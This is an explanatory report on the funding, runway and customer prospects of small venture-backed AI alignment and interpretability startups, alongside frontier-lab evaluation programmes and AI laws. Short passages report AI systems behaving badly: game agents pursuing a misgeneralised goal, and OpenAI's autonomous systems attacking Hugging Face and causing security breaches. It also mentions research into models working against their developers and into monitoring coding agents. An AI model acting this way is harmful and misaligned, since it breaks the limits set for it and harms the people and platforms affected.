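# Small venture-backed AI alignment startups and their search for a market

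## What these companies are and what they set out to do

Small venture-backed AI alignment startups raise private investment for research on making AI systems do what people intend, then have to find someone to pay for the results. Several appeared from 2022 onwards, when universities, non-profits and a few large AI companies did most of this research. These startups include Aligned AI, SynthLabs, Guide Labs, Tilde, Leap Labs, Martian and Softmax.

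### Alignment, interpretability and how AI systems learn

Researchers use *alignment* to mean both the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and the work on that problem. Metz (2024) explained in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* that AI software does not always do what its builders want, and that people also disagree about what it should do. *Interpretability* is research that explains what happens inside a trained AI model, or that builds models whose workings people can read. It can help with alignment, since a developer who knows why a model gave a bad answer has a better chance of correcting it. It also has uses largely unrelated to safety, such as finding patterns in scientific data.

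Both fields exist because of the way AI systems learn. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next one slightly more probable, and repeats this over a huge body of text. In a second phase, called post-training, developers turn this text predictor into a usable assistant, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other models score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reinforcement learning agent that plays a game or controls a robot also learns from scores, gradually taking rewarded actions more often.

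Nobody writes the goal into such an agent, so it can learn the wrong one. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, described an example from CoinRun, a simple video game that OpenAI researchers created in 2018. In the original game the coin always lay in the lower right corner, by the exit, and agents learned to head there. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it. In such cases of *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. The training scores could not have revealed the mistake, because getting the coin and going to the lower right earned the same reward. Looking inside the network would not have revealed it easily either, since training produces numbers and no list of goals.

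### The terms of startup finance

*Venture capital* is money that a fund invests for a share of a young company, in the hope that a few investments will repay the whole fund many times over. If a fund puts equal sums into ten companies, seven fail, and two return only what the fund put in, the tenth must return eight times its investment for the fund to break even and twenty-eight times for the fund to triple its money. Venture investors therefore need companies that could become very large, so a research group that could sustain itself modestly on consulting fees is a poor fit.

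A company's first outside money often comes from individuals, in an *angel round*. In EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, Gorman, the company's chief executive, said it was funded by "bootstrapping and angel investments". Bootstrapping means relying on the founders' own resources and whatever the business earns. A *seed round* is also early money, but it comes mainly from funds. When Microsoft's venture fund M12 co-led the seed round of SynthLabs, Stewart and Dixit (2024) wrote in *Why We Invested In Synth Labs* that they expected the money to pay for a larger team, further research and a first product for selected partners. Later rounds are usually larger and are named by letter, starting with Series A.

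A company's *runway* is how long it can operate before its money runs out. A company with $1.2 million in the bank that spends $100,000 a month more than it earns has a runway of twelve months. Before the runway ends, it must raise another round, earn more or spend less. It hopes to reach *product-market fit* in that time, meaning that enough customers want and pay for its product to sustain the company. If it doesn't, the founders may change course, or *pivot*, to a different product, customer or research goal. This is routine for an ordinary software company, but a company that exists to pursue a particular research programme may have to give up that programme.

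### The seven companies

The seven companies are small and for-profit, have taken or sought money from outside investors, and began with an alignment or interpretability agenda. Some fit this description slightly imperfectly. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes that company as a benefit corporation, a form that commits a business to a social purpose alongside profit, while Companies House, the British company register, lists it as an ordinary private limited company. Martian had five people at the time of its seed round, according to The Information, and Softmax began with ten. Size excludes Goodfire, an interpretability company that raised a $50 million Series A within a year of its founding, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. It also excludes Conjecture, a larger venture-backed company in London that was founded before most of the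 seven.

| Company | Founded or launched | Founders | Place | First stated research goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | Incorporated December 2021 | Rebecca Gorman, Stuart Armstrong | Oxford, England | Make AI systems carry human values over correctly into new situations |
| Martian | 2022 | Shriyash Upadhyay, Etan Ginsberg | San Francisco | Understand AI models fully enough to have a theory of machine intelligence |
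| Leap Labs | Launched 2023 | Jessica Rumbelow | Incorporated in the US | Build a "universal interpretability engine" for any kind of model |
| SynthLabs | Launched February 2024 | Louis Castricato, Nathan Lile, Francis deSouza | Not stated at launch | Build tools that evaluate and align language models automatically |
| Guide Labs | Launched March 2024 | Julius Adebayo | Not stated at launch | Build models that reliably explain their own outputs |
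| Tilde | 2024 (disputed) | Not named in its public profiles | Palo Alto or San Francisco | Find the building blocks of model computation and use them to steer behaviour |
| Softmax | Launched 2025 | Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein, David Bloomin | San Francisco | Work out how humans and AIs can come to share goals as members of one group |

Aligned AI had the most sweeping thesis. According to Fortune (2023), Gorman met Armstrong at a talk where Armstrong argued that an AI will misjudge what a person wants if it knows only how the person behaves. Their joint research led to the idea of *value extrapolation*, which means carrying values that a system has learned in one context over into another. Armstrong called solving it "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". In *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI* (2022), he proposed to sell "alignment as a service" for limited AI systems first, reasoning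 that companies already value algorithms that do not misbehave in new situations. Readers of the post were friendly but had doubts. One asked what had changed to make an old problem solvable. Another warned that selling the service might depend as much on persuasion as on technology, and suggested bundling it with things that companies already bought, such as help with bias and privacy.

SynthLabs grew out of a project at EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab where Castricato and Lile had worked; deSouza had run the biotechnology company Illumina. Its founders' aim was more modest than settling what a model should value. Lile told Metz that the early tools were about letting users "decide what alignment means for your business or your personal preferences". Softmax started from what Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, called "organic alignment", in which peers find their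 roles in a larger whole as cells do in a body. He contrasted this with the "hierarchical" kind, in which a developer steers and controls a model.

The three companies used the word "alignment" for different things. Aligned AI offered protection against a specific technical failure, SynthLabs offered customisation, and Softmax at first offered a research programme with no obvious buyer.

The other four companies started from interpretability, but they differed on whether to explain existing models or build new ones. Guide Labs (2024) chose to build. Its launch post argued that experts in medicine, lending and drug discovery need to know why a model gave an answer, as well as the answer itself. Guide Labs maintains that when developers train a model for performance alone, explanations drawn from it afterwards are mostly unrelated to how it makes decisions and can mislead. If this is right,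 it counts against much of what the other three companies proposed to do.

Leap Labs planned software that would take in any model, ideally with its training data, and explain in readable form what the model had learned. Its founding aims included slowing down powerful general-purpose systems by exposing their weaknesses, speeding up narrow scientific ones, and eventually placing a safety-focused interpretability system in every leading lab. Tilde set out to uncover "the fundamental building blocks of model computation" and to steer models precisely, according to its self-description on startups.gallery. Martian wanted to convert models into simpler forms, for example from tables of numbers into programs that people can read. Upadhyay described the goal as a theory of machine intelligence "as robust as our theories of logic or calculus" in the launch release *Martian Invents Model Router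 that Beats GPT-4* (2023), published by Prosus. A launch text reposted by Founder Lodge (2023) also raised the prospect of guaranteeing that an AI would never break the law or end humanity.

Martian also promised faster, cheaper and more accurate models in its launch text, and Tilde, in its profile on the jobs site Built In, offers AI that is both "maximally safe and performant". A customer could therefore want either company's work without caring about safety. That makes sales easier, but it also means that commercial success would not by itself show that anyone was paying for alignment.

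### How to read the evidence

Private companies seldom publish their revenue or name their customers. US law does not require most of them to publish accounts, and British law has let small companies file accounts that leave out their income. Most of what the public knows about these seven startups comes from the companies, their investors, and journalists who interviewed both.

Startup trackers, the websites that compile company profiles, are often not independent sources, because they copy from one another and from company websites. Some evidently match news to companies by name alone. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* mixes the Californian company with a Latvian language-technology firm called Tilde, an academic method for ranking search results called TILDE, and a platform for AI agents called Tilde.run. Startups.fm's *Tilde* gives the founding year as 2020,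 and Simplify's *Tilde Research* gives 2024. The later year seems more likely because it fits the company's early published work, such as *Sieve*, a December 2024 case study by Karvonen, Pai and colleagues.

The official record at Companies House shows that Aligned AI was incorporated on 13 December 2021. The tracker femtech.health's *Aligned AI Company* gives the founding date as 1 January 2021, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown day. Its funding total is also far below the single angel round that Kahn reported. Fortune also gave inconsistent ages for the company, which it described in August 2023 as "two years in" and in September as one year old. The only source for Martian's founding year of 2022 is another tracker, BounceWatch's *Martian*, though the year fits the company's release of a first product in March 2023, which Cerebral Valley reported.

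A funding round is the easiest event to establish, because an investor's statement, a regulatory filing or a news report that names the investors is enough. The amount may still be undisclosed, as it was at SynthLabs' launch, and the reported date is usually that of the announcement, which can come well after the investment. Prosus, an investor in Martian, published the company's launch release, which is good evidence that the round took place. The release names no customer, and it is much weaker evidence for the claim that Martian's product beat GPT-4, which is based on the company's own tests.

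It is harder to confirm who a company's customers are. The best evidence is a statement by the customer, a public contract, or a case study in which a named customer describes what it bought. A logo on a company's website may mean a paid contract, a free trial, or one employee who signed up. Downloads of free software show interest, and a research partnership shows that somebody thought the work was worth their time, but neither shows that anyone paid.

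Closures are the hardest events to document, because companies announce their launches but founders often let a failed company lapse without saying so. A dissolution recorded in an official register can confirm a closure, as can a statement by a founder or a buyer. An active listing is weak evidence that a company is still operating. Companies House listed Aligned AI as active in 2024, which shows that it still existed legally but not that it had staff, customers or a research programme. A website that nobody has updated for a year may suggest a closure but doesn't prove one, since a small team may simply have stopped writing. Companies that failed before anyone noticed them leave no record to find, so the seven companies probably give too favourable a picture of how such ventures fare.

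## How much money they raised and how long it lasts

The seven companies' published funding rounds range from $730,000 to $9.3 million. SynthLabs and Softmax have not said how much they raised, and the figures for Tilde and Leap Labs come only from startup trackers.

### The funding rounds

Guide Labs announced the largest of these rounds, a $9.3 million seed led by Initialized Capital. Y Combinator, Tectonic Ventures, Lombardstreet Ventures, Pioneer Fund, E14 Fund and several individuals also invested. Some sources date the round to November 2024 and others to December 2025. November 2024 is possible but unconfirmed. December 2025 is too late, because the company's undated announcement was already online in September 2025. The December date probably comes from Amit Chowdhry's article on the news site Pulse 2.0, published on 8 December 2025, which rounded the sum to $9 million and covered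 the funding together with a new language model.

Martian raised a $9 million seed round from NEA, Prosus Ventures, Carya Venture Partners and General Catalyst, according to Prosus' *Martian, the first AI model-routing platform, emerges from stealth* (2023). The Information reported that NEA and Prosus Ventures led the round together. Accounts of later funding conflict. In September 2024, FinSMEs' *Martian Raises $9M in Funding* gave the same sum and added Accenture Ventures to the investors. BounceWatch lists Accenture's investment as a separate round of unknown size, while another tracker, Extruct, lists a second $9 million seed on the same day, for a total of $18 million. Extruct has probably counted the 2023 money twice.

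There is good evidence for two funding rounds, but some details are missing. Kahn reported Aligned AI's $730,000 angel round and $24 million valuation but did not name the investors. SynthLabs declined to tell Metz how much it had raised from Microsoft's M12 and First Spark Ventures, the fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

The evidence for the other three companies is weaker. An event listing, Deep Tech Week's *Softmax*, names Andreessen Horowitz, Lionheart Ventures and Plural as investors in 2025 without identifying the lead investor. For Tilde, Distill Intelligence lists an $8 million seed round led by Khosla Ventures, and also names Bain Capital Ventures, Forgepoint Capital and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. This tracker confuses several organisations called Tilde, although these investors do fit the Californian one. Simplify also mentions Khosla but gives no total,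 and no statement from Tilde or an investor has been found to confirm the $8 million.

Extruct's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* lists a $3 million investment in Leap Labs by the venture firm Speedinvest, dated 1 January 2023. The date looks like a placeholder, since the company launched that year and was still seeking investment in its launch post, *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*. In a later profile, Leap Labs says that its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, secured funding, but doesn't give the amount or name the investor.

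| Company | Date | Round and sum | Lead investor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | Reported September 2023 | Angel, $730,000 | Not named | Kahn |
| Martian | Listed as January 2023 | Pre-seed, undisclosed | Not named | BounceWatch |
| Martian | Announced November 2023 | Seed, $9 million | NEA and Prosus Ventures | Prosus; The Information |
| Martian | September 2024 | Later investment, undisclosed | Accenture Ventures, the only investor listed | BounceWatch |
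| SynthLabs | Announced February 2024 | Seed, undisclosed | M12 and First Spark Ventures | Metz |
| Guide Labs | By September 2025 | Seed, $9.3 million | Initialized Capital | Guide Labs |
| Softmax | 2025 | Undisclosed | Unclear | Deep Tech Week |
| Tilde | Unknown | Seed, $8 million, unconfirmed | Khosla Ventures | Distill Intelligence |
| Leap Labs | Uncertain | Seed, $3 million, unconfirmed | Speedinvest | Extruct |

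None of these sources reports a 2026 funding round for any of the seven startups. That is only weak evidence that there were none, since most of the sources are older and a private company can raise money without announcing it.

### How long $9.3 million lasts

None of the companies publishes its spending, but a rough calculation shows what a seed round can pay for. Suppose a lab has ten employees, each costing $250,000 a year including taxes and benefits, and spends another $300,000 on its office, lawyers and software. It has no income and rents AI chips around the clock at $2.50 per chip per hour.

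| Yearly cost | Lab renting 32 chips | Lab renting 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Office, lawyers and software | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Computing | $0.7 million | $2.8 million |
| Total | $3.5 million | $5.6 million |
| Runway on $9.3 million | 32 months | 20 months |

The second lab spends as much on computing as on everything else combined. A company that trains its own language models, as Guide Labs does, is probably closer to this case than one that studies existing models. If its founders start raising money six months before they run out, they have about fourteen months to produce something that will persuade investors.

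A customer contract that brought in $1.2 million a year, with no added costs, would extend the second lab's runway by about five months and the first lab's by more than sixteen.

The date of a round therefore matters almost as much as its size. On the heavier budget, $9.3 million raised in November 2024 would have run out in July 2026, but the same amount raised in September 2025 would last until May 2027. For Martian, the number of employees matters more. With 32 rented chips and the five people it had in 2023, $9 million would last until November 2027, but with ten people it would have run out in mid-2026. No large second round has been reported, which is consistent with Martian having stayed small, earned some revenue or received more from Accenture than anyone has disclosed.

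Aligned AI had much less to spend. At $250,000 a person, its $730,000 would pay about three people for a year and leave nothing for computing. Salaries are lower in Oxford than in San Francisco, but even at half that cost per person, the money would pay only about six.

Softmax planned to go without income for some time. In a June 2025 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), Shear compared its approach to pharmaceutical research, with discovery first and no near-term business model. Drug companies can work this way because a successful drug has a patent and an obvious set of buyers. It is less clear who would buy a discovery about alignment, or whether a patent could protect it.

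### What investors need in return

A valuation is the price that a company and its investors agree on for the whole business. It may or may not include the new money, and Kahn did not specify which applied to Aligned AI's $24 million valuation. The $0.73 million investment bought about 3% of the company either way, or more exactly 3.04% (0.73 ÷ 24) if the valuation included the new money and 2.95% (0.73 ÷ 24.73) if it did not. The founders gave up very little of the company, but they accepted a high valuation for a business with so little money, and later investors would expect progress that justified a still higher one.

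Suppose a seed investor wants ten times its money back. If the company never sells more shares, its value must rise to ten times the valuation in the seed round. Most startups do sell more shares, and each sale leaves earlier investors with a smaller percentage, an effect called dilution. If P is the seed valuation including the new money, and the company later holds n rounds that each sell a fraction d of it, the value it must reach is:

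V = 10 × P ÷ (1 − d)ⁿ

Guide Labs has not published a valuation. If its $9.3 million bought 20% of the company, the company was worth $46.5 million after the investment. For those investors to make a tenfold return, it would have to be worth $465 million if it raised no further rounds, or about $727 million if it raised two more that each sold 20%. For Aligned AI, the corresponding figures are $240 million and $375 million, assuming its valuation included the new money.

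If a buyer would pay ten times a company's annual revenue, a price of $727 million implies revenue of about $73 million a year, far more than a few research contracts would bring in. Even a tenfold return may not be enough, because the fund described earlier needed twenty-eight times its investment from its single winner to reach its goal of tripling its money. On the same assumptions, Guide Labs would have to be worth about $2 billion to be that winner.

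### How Goodfire raised much more

Goodfire, an interpretability company, started with less money than Martian or Guide Labs. Lightspeed Venture Partners led its $7 million seed round in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire publicly pitched a tool that software developers could use to find and correct faults inside AI models without expensive retraining. As evidence of demand, Deng cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour.

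Eight months later, Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic also investing, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). By then Goodfire was promoting a platform called Ember, which it said would work with any model and give users direct access to the model's internal workings. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation that partnered with Goodfire, said the company's tools had helped extract new biological concepts from a model trained on DNA.

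Goodfire's third round, led by B Capital in February 2026, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes an expanded product, a "model design environment" for shaping how models learn, monitoring them in use and extracting scientific knowledge from them. The company reported that it had halved one language model's rate of false statements and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. The three announced rounds add up to $207 million, close to the $209 million Bloomberg total cited in Ben's Bites' *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*.

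Over the three announcements, Goodfire's public pitch changed from helping developers fix models to changing how the industry builds them, which is a much larger market if the technique works. Its private presentations to investors may have differed. None of the announcements gives any revenue, and investors seem to have been paying for research results, well-known partners and the team. Work-Bench, one of the investors, wrote in *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* that it had known the chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed his previous company, an advantage that researchers starting their first company rarely have.

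Goodfire's early investors have done very well on paper. If the seed round and the second round each sold 20% of the company, and the $1.25 billion valuation included the new money, the seed investors' $7 million stake was worth about $176 million in February 2026, 25 times what they put in. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. At $5 billion, and with no further dilution, the seed investors' stake would be worth about 100 times what they put in.

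OpenRouter, which like Martian directs customers' requests to different AI models, raised $113 million in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenRouter Raises $113 Million to Expand AI Model Marketplace*, a person familiar with the deal put the company's valuation at $1.3 billion, more than double the previous year's. Investors were evidently willing to fund this kind of service, but OpenRouter did not need a theory of machine intelligence to sell it.

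### Grants for the same research

Researchers can also start a company with grants, which they never have to repay, as Leap Labs did. ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* describes a grant for starting an interpretability organisation, with the plan that commercial uses would eventually pay for its long-term research. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* records a further grant of $230,000, made as part of the foundation's work on the risks of advanced AI. The company had little business when it entered a startup contest at The AI Conference, where it listed eleven scientific collaborations but was still negotiating its first pilot project with an industrial customer.

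The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, offers much more money in total. It started with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, at most 7.5% of the total. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

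Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. At $1.30 to the pound, the average is $585,000, not far below Aligned AI's angel round. The largest grant would have exceeded that round, and the recipient would have kept all of its shares. Matching Guide Labs' $9.3 million seed round would take about seven of the largest grants, so a lab that needs to train large models could hardly rely on this programme alone.

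The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, whose partners include Sympatico Ventures, also offers venture capital from private funders for "commercial alignment solutions", as well as computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers. A team could in principle use a grant to test an idea and seek investment only if it found something to sell. The institute originally promised another round of applications for summer 2026, but has since closed applications and said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it still expected to offer other academic grants.

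## Who might pay for alignment work

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have shown the most interest in outside alignment and interpretability work, but some of the outsiders they want to work with refuse their money. Governments also pay, mostly through grants and small contracts. Ordinary businesses are the largest group of possible customers, but most have cheaper ways to get what they want.

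### Frontier labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of money and need alignment research, but they employ their own researchers, who can work with unreleased models and the data behind them. A startup usually has to develop its method on public models and then persuade a lab that it will work on a much larger model. If the startup publishes the method to show that it works, the lab can copy it.

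AI labs pay for a small trade in evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, because they can't provide an outside opinion of themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that third-party assessments help to confirm safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust. When Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, it cited "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations. It had reason to sound optimistic because it was also announcing a seed round, and it didn't disclose its revenue. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2025 and a test of the lab's mathematics system in 2026. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, so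 these were probably worth at least that much.

An evaluation can reveal a fault without fixing it, and most alignment startups hoped to sell the fix. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire came closer to such a sale. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who once worked at OpenAI. A lab that lacks a skill can hire the person or buy the company instead of becoming a customer. Investors may be delighted with an acquisition, but it ends the independent business. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

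### Businesses that use AI models

A business that runs a customer service chatbot or a coding assistant wants it to work without causing expensive trouble. The McKinsey survey that Deng cited suggests that such trouble is common, but businesses can rewrite the model's instructions, have staff check its work or switch to a better model from a large lab. They can also install a filter, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that looks harmful.

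These remedies may leave little for an alignment company to sell. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and gives a bad answer in 1% of them, and each bad answer costs $5 in refunds and staff time. The total loss is $50,000 a year. A filter that catches 80% of the bad answers reduces the loss to $10,000, and a better model that halves the remaining errors reduces it to $5,000. An alignment startup that could eliminate every remaining error would save this customer only $5,000 a year.

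Companies have more reason to pay for alignment work if one failure could cost millions, as it could with an AI agent that moves money or deletes files. Apollo Research chose this market for its first products, which monitor and control AI coding agents. It planned to start with companies that build or use the most advanced agents and adapt the tools for a broader market later. This monitoring catches bad actions but doesn't necessarily change the model's tendency to attempt them, so even these customers may be buying something closer to a filter than a solution to the alignment problem.

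Goodfire's early prices give a rough idea of what interpretability could earn. It charged $0.35 per million tokens (word fragments) with a small model and $1.90 with a larger one, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, names the Japanese internet company Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, as early partners that used Goodfire's Ember platform. The profile dates these partnerships to before 2024, which must be a mistake because Goodfire started in June 2024.

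A customer that used the larger model at this limit all year would have processed about 26 billion tokens and paid just under $50,000. It would take nearly 1,500 such customers to produce $73 million a year, the revenue needed for the tenfold return calculated earlier for Guide Labs. Large customers may have negotiated higher limits, but at list prices a handful of well-known partners could not have supported a venture-backed company.

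### Lending and medicine

Regulated industries have a stronger reason to pay for interpretability, because they sometimes have to explain a decision. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons, either with the rejection or on request. A lender can meet this duty by using a simple scoring model that shows how many points each factor added or removed. It can also use free software that estimates how much each factor influenced a more complicated model. If Guide Labs is right that such after-the-fact explanations can mislead, some lenders have a legal problem without knowing it, but most will probably pay to solve it only after a regulator or court objects.

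US law gives makers of medical software an incentive to use interpretable models. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so an interpretable model might reach the market faster. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, which is one of the main uses of AI in medicine. Makers of that software rely mainly on evidence that it performs well, which they can collect without knowing how the model works inside.

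Contrary Research reports that 77% of companies in 2022 considered AI compliance a top priority, but they may spend the resulting budgets on lawyers, consultants and record-keeping software rather than alignment work.

### Open models and scientific research

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download and alter them. These developers need the same training methods as others, but they earn less directly from each user, and a user can retrain the model and undo their safety work. The startups have mostly used open models for their own work, which they can do without having the developer as a customer. Goodfire built Ember around two of Meta's Llama models, and Tilde used a Llama model to demonstrate its methods, according to Contrary Research.

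Scientific laboratories want to learn from models trained on their data, but many lack people who can study a neural network's internal workings. Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute is the most fully described case. The institute had trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's layers. This small network represents the layer's activity as a few active features out of many. Some features matched known landmarks in DNA, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Others marked DNA that viruses had left behind. In a test on a full set of DNA data, most of the features matched known biology well.

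These results are good evidence that the method can identify what a biological model has learned, but weaker evidence of a market, because rediscovering known biology has little commercial value and the Arc Institute is a non-profit partner. Goodfire announced a similar partnership in materials science with Radical AI in August 2025. A drug company could pay far more than an academic group, but it would want a promising drug or a medical test, and would compare interpretability with every other way of finding one.

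### A benefit that everyone shares

Some of the value of alignment goes to people who never pay for it. For example, a method that cost $50 million to develop and lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point would save the world $10 billion on average. A lab can lose no more than it is worth, so it might bear only a thousandth of the damage. Its share of the benefit would then be $10 million, and it would lose $40 million by paying for the method alone. Ten such labs would gain $100 million between them, twice the cost, but each would do best if another lab paid and published the result. Economists call something a *public good* when nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid and one person's use leaves no less for others.

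A startup could keep its method secret and charge for it. Then only its customers would be safer, and outside researchers could not check whether the method worked.

Some alignment research pays for itself, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. In 2022, one reader of Aligned AI's launch post pointed out that OpenAI had greatly improved its language models by training them on human rankings of their answers. OpenAI did that work itself, and labs have a strong incentive to keep the profitable parts of alignment in-house. That leaves outsiders with more of the work that benefits everyone but has no obvious buyer.

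Governments are the usual buyers of public goods, and they pay for some alignment work. Besides the British grants for alignment research, the AI Security Institute supports METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing this risk. Epoch AI lists technical consultations for the same office in 2026. These payments went to research organisations for advice and measurement. A venture-backed company would need much larger contracts, or many more of them.

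### Do new laws create buyers?

A law can make a developer pay for safety work that benefits the public. The main AI laws do this to some extent, although they mostly require documents.

| Law | Timetable | Main duties | What a company must buy from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | Nothing |
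| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | An audit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Keep technical documentation; for the most capable models, also test for and reduce serious risks | Nothing under the Act itself |
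| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Originally August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, meet standards of accuracy | Usually nothing for credit scoring; outside approval for many medical devices |

California's law creates some indirect demand by requiring large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, even if they used none. In New York, the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A fine of less than 0.2% of revenue is a weak reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on research.

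The Illinois law is the clearest case of guaranteed demand, but few companies are large enough to need the audits. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year, startups would share a $10 million annual market with accountants and established testing firms. An auditor mainly needs access, records and a standard to check them against. It may need better methods for detecting deception in a model, but it can often buy or borrow those instead of funding their invention. US law bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and a startup that audited a lab after selling it alignment tools would likely have a similar conflict of interest.

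European rules reach more businesses. Credit scoring counts as a high-risk use, and lenders will need systems whose output their staff can interpret and use properly. That should help a company like Guide Labs, although the Act doesn't require any one kind of model. Most providers of credit-scoring systems can also assess their own compliance. For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. Delays are a serious problem for startups that expect to sell to companies preparing for the high-risk rules. The current proposal would delay those rules by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, which is nearly the entire runway of the lab with 128 rented chips.

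None of these laws requires a company to fund basic alignment research. They could still increase demand for it if regulators or auditors start rejecting weak evidence of safety, because developers would then need better methods to get a product approved or pass an audit.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The largest recent increase in demand followed a security incident. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records similar commitments by other frontier companies that month. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named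 four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Mowshowitz stressed that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, although OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | Type of organisation | Work at OpenAI | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Non-profit | Six-week review of internal alignment tests | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
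| METR | Non-profit | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's general policy is to take no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Six staff for four months, studying whether models work against their developers | Unclear |
| Goodfire | Venture-backed company | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear |

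Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Critics had expected more from the wider programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to its employees.

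Refusing a fee makes an assessor more credible, but someone else must pay its staff. METR relies on donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, and doesn't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that such policies don't make the field independent, because many evaluators depend on money from the effective altruism movement and share staff and board members with one another and with industry. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI and worked at the charitable funder Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight.

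Whether or not donations compromise an evaluator, they make it harder for a startup to compete in the same market, because the startup must charge for work that respected non-profits will do for free.

OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. If OpenAI is paying, this is one of the clearest examples of a frontier lab buying interpretability work from a startup. Goodfire had by then raised over $200 million, so its work with OpenAI doesn't show that a company with a $9 million seed round could get a similar arrangement.

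### The 2022 debate about customers

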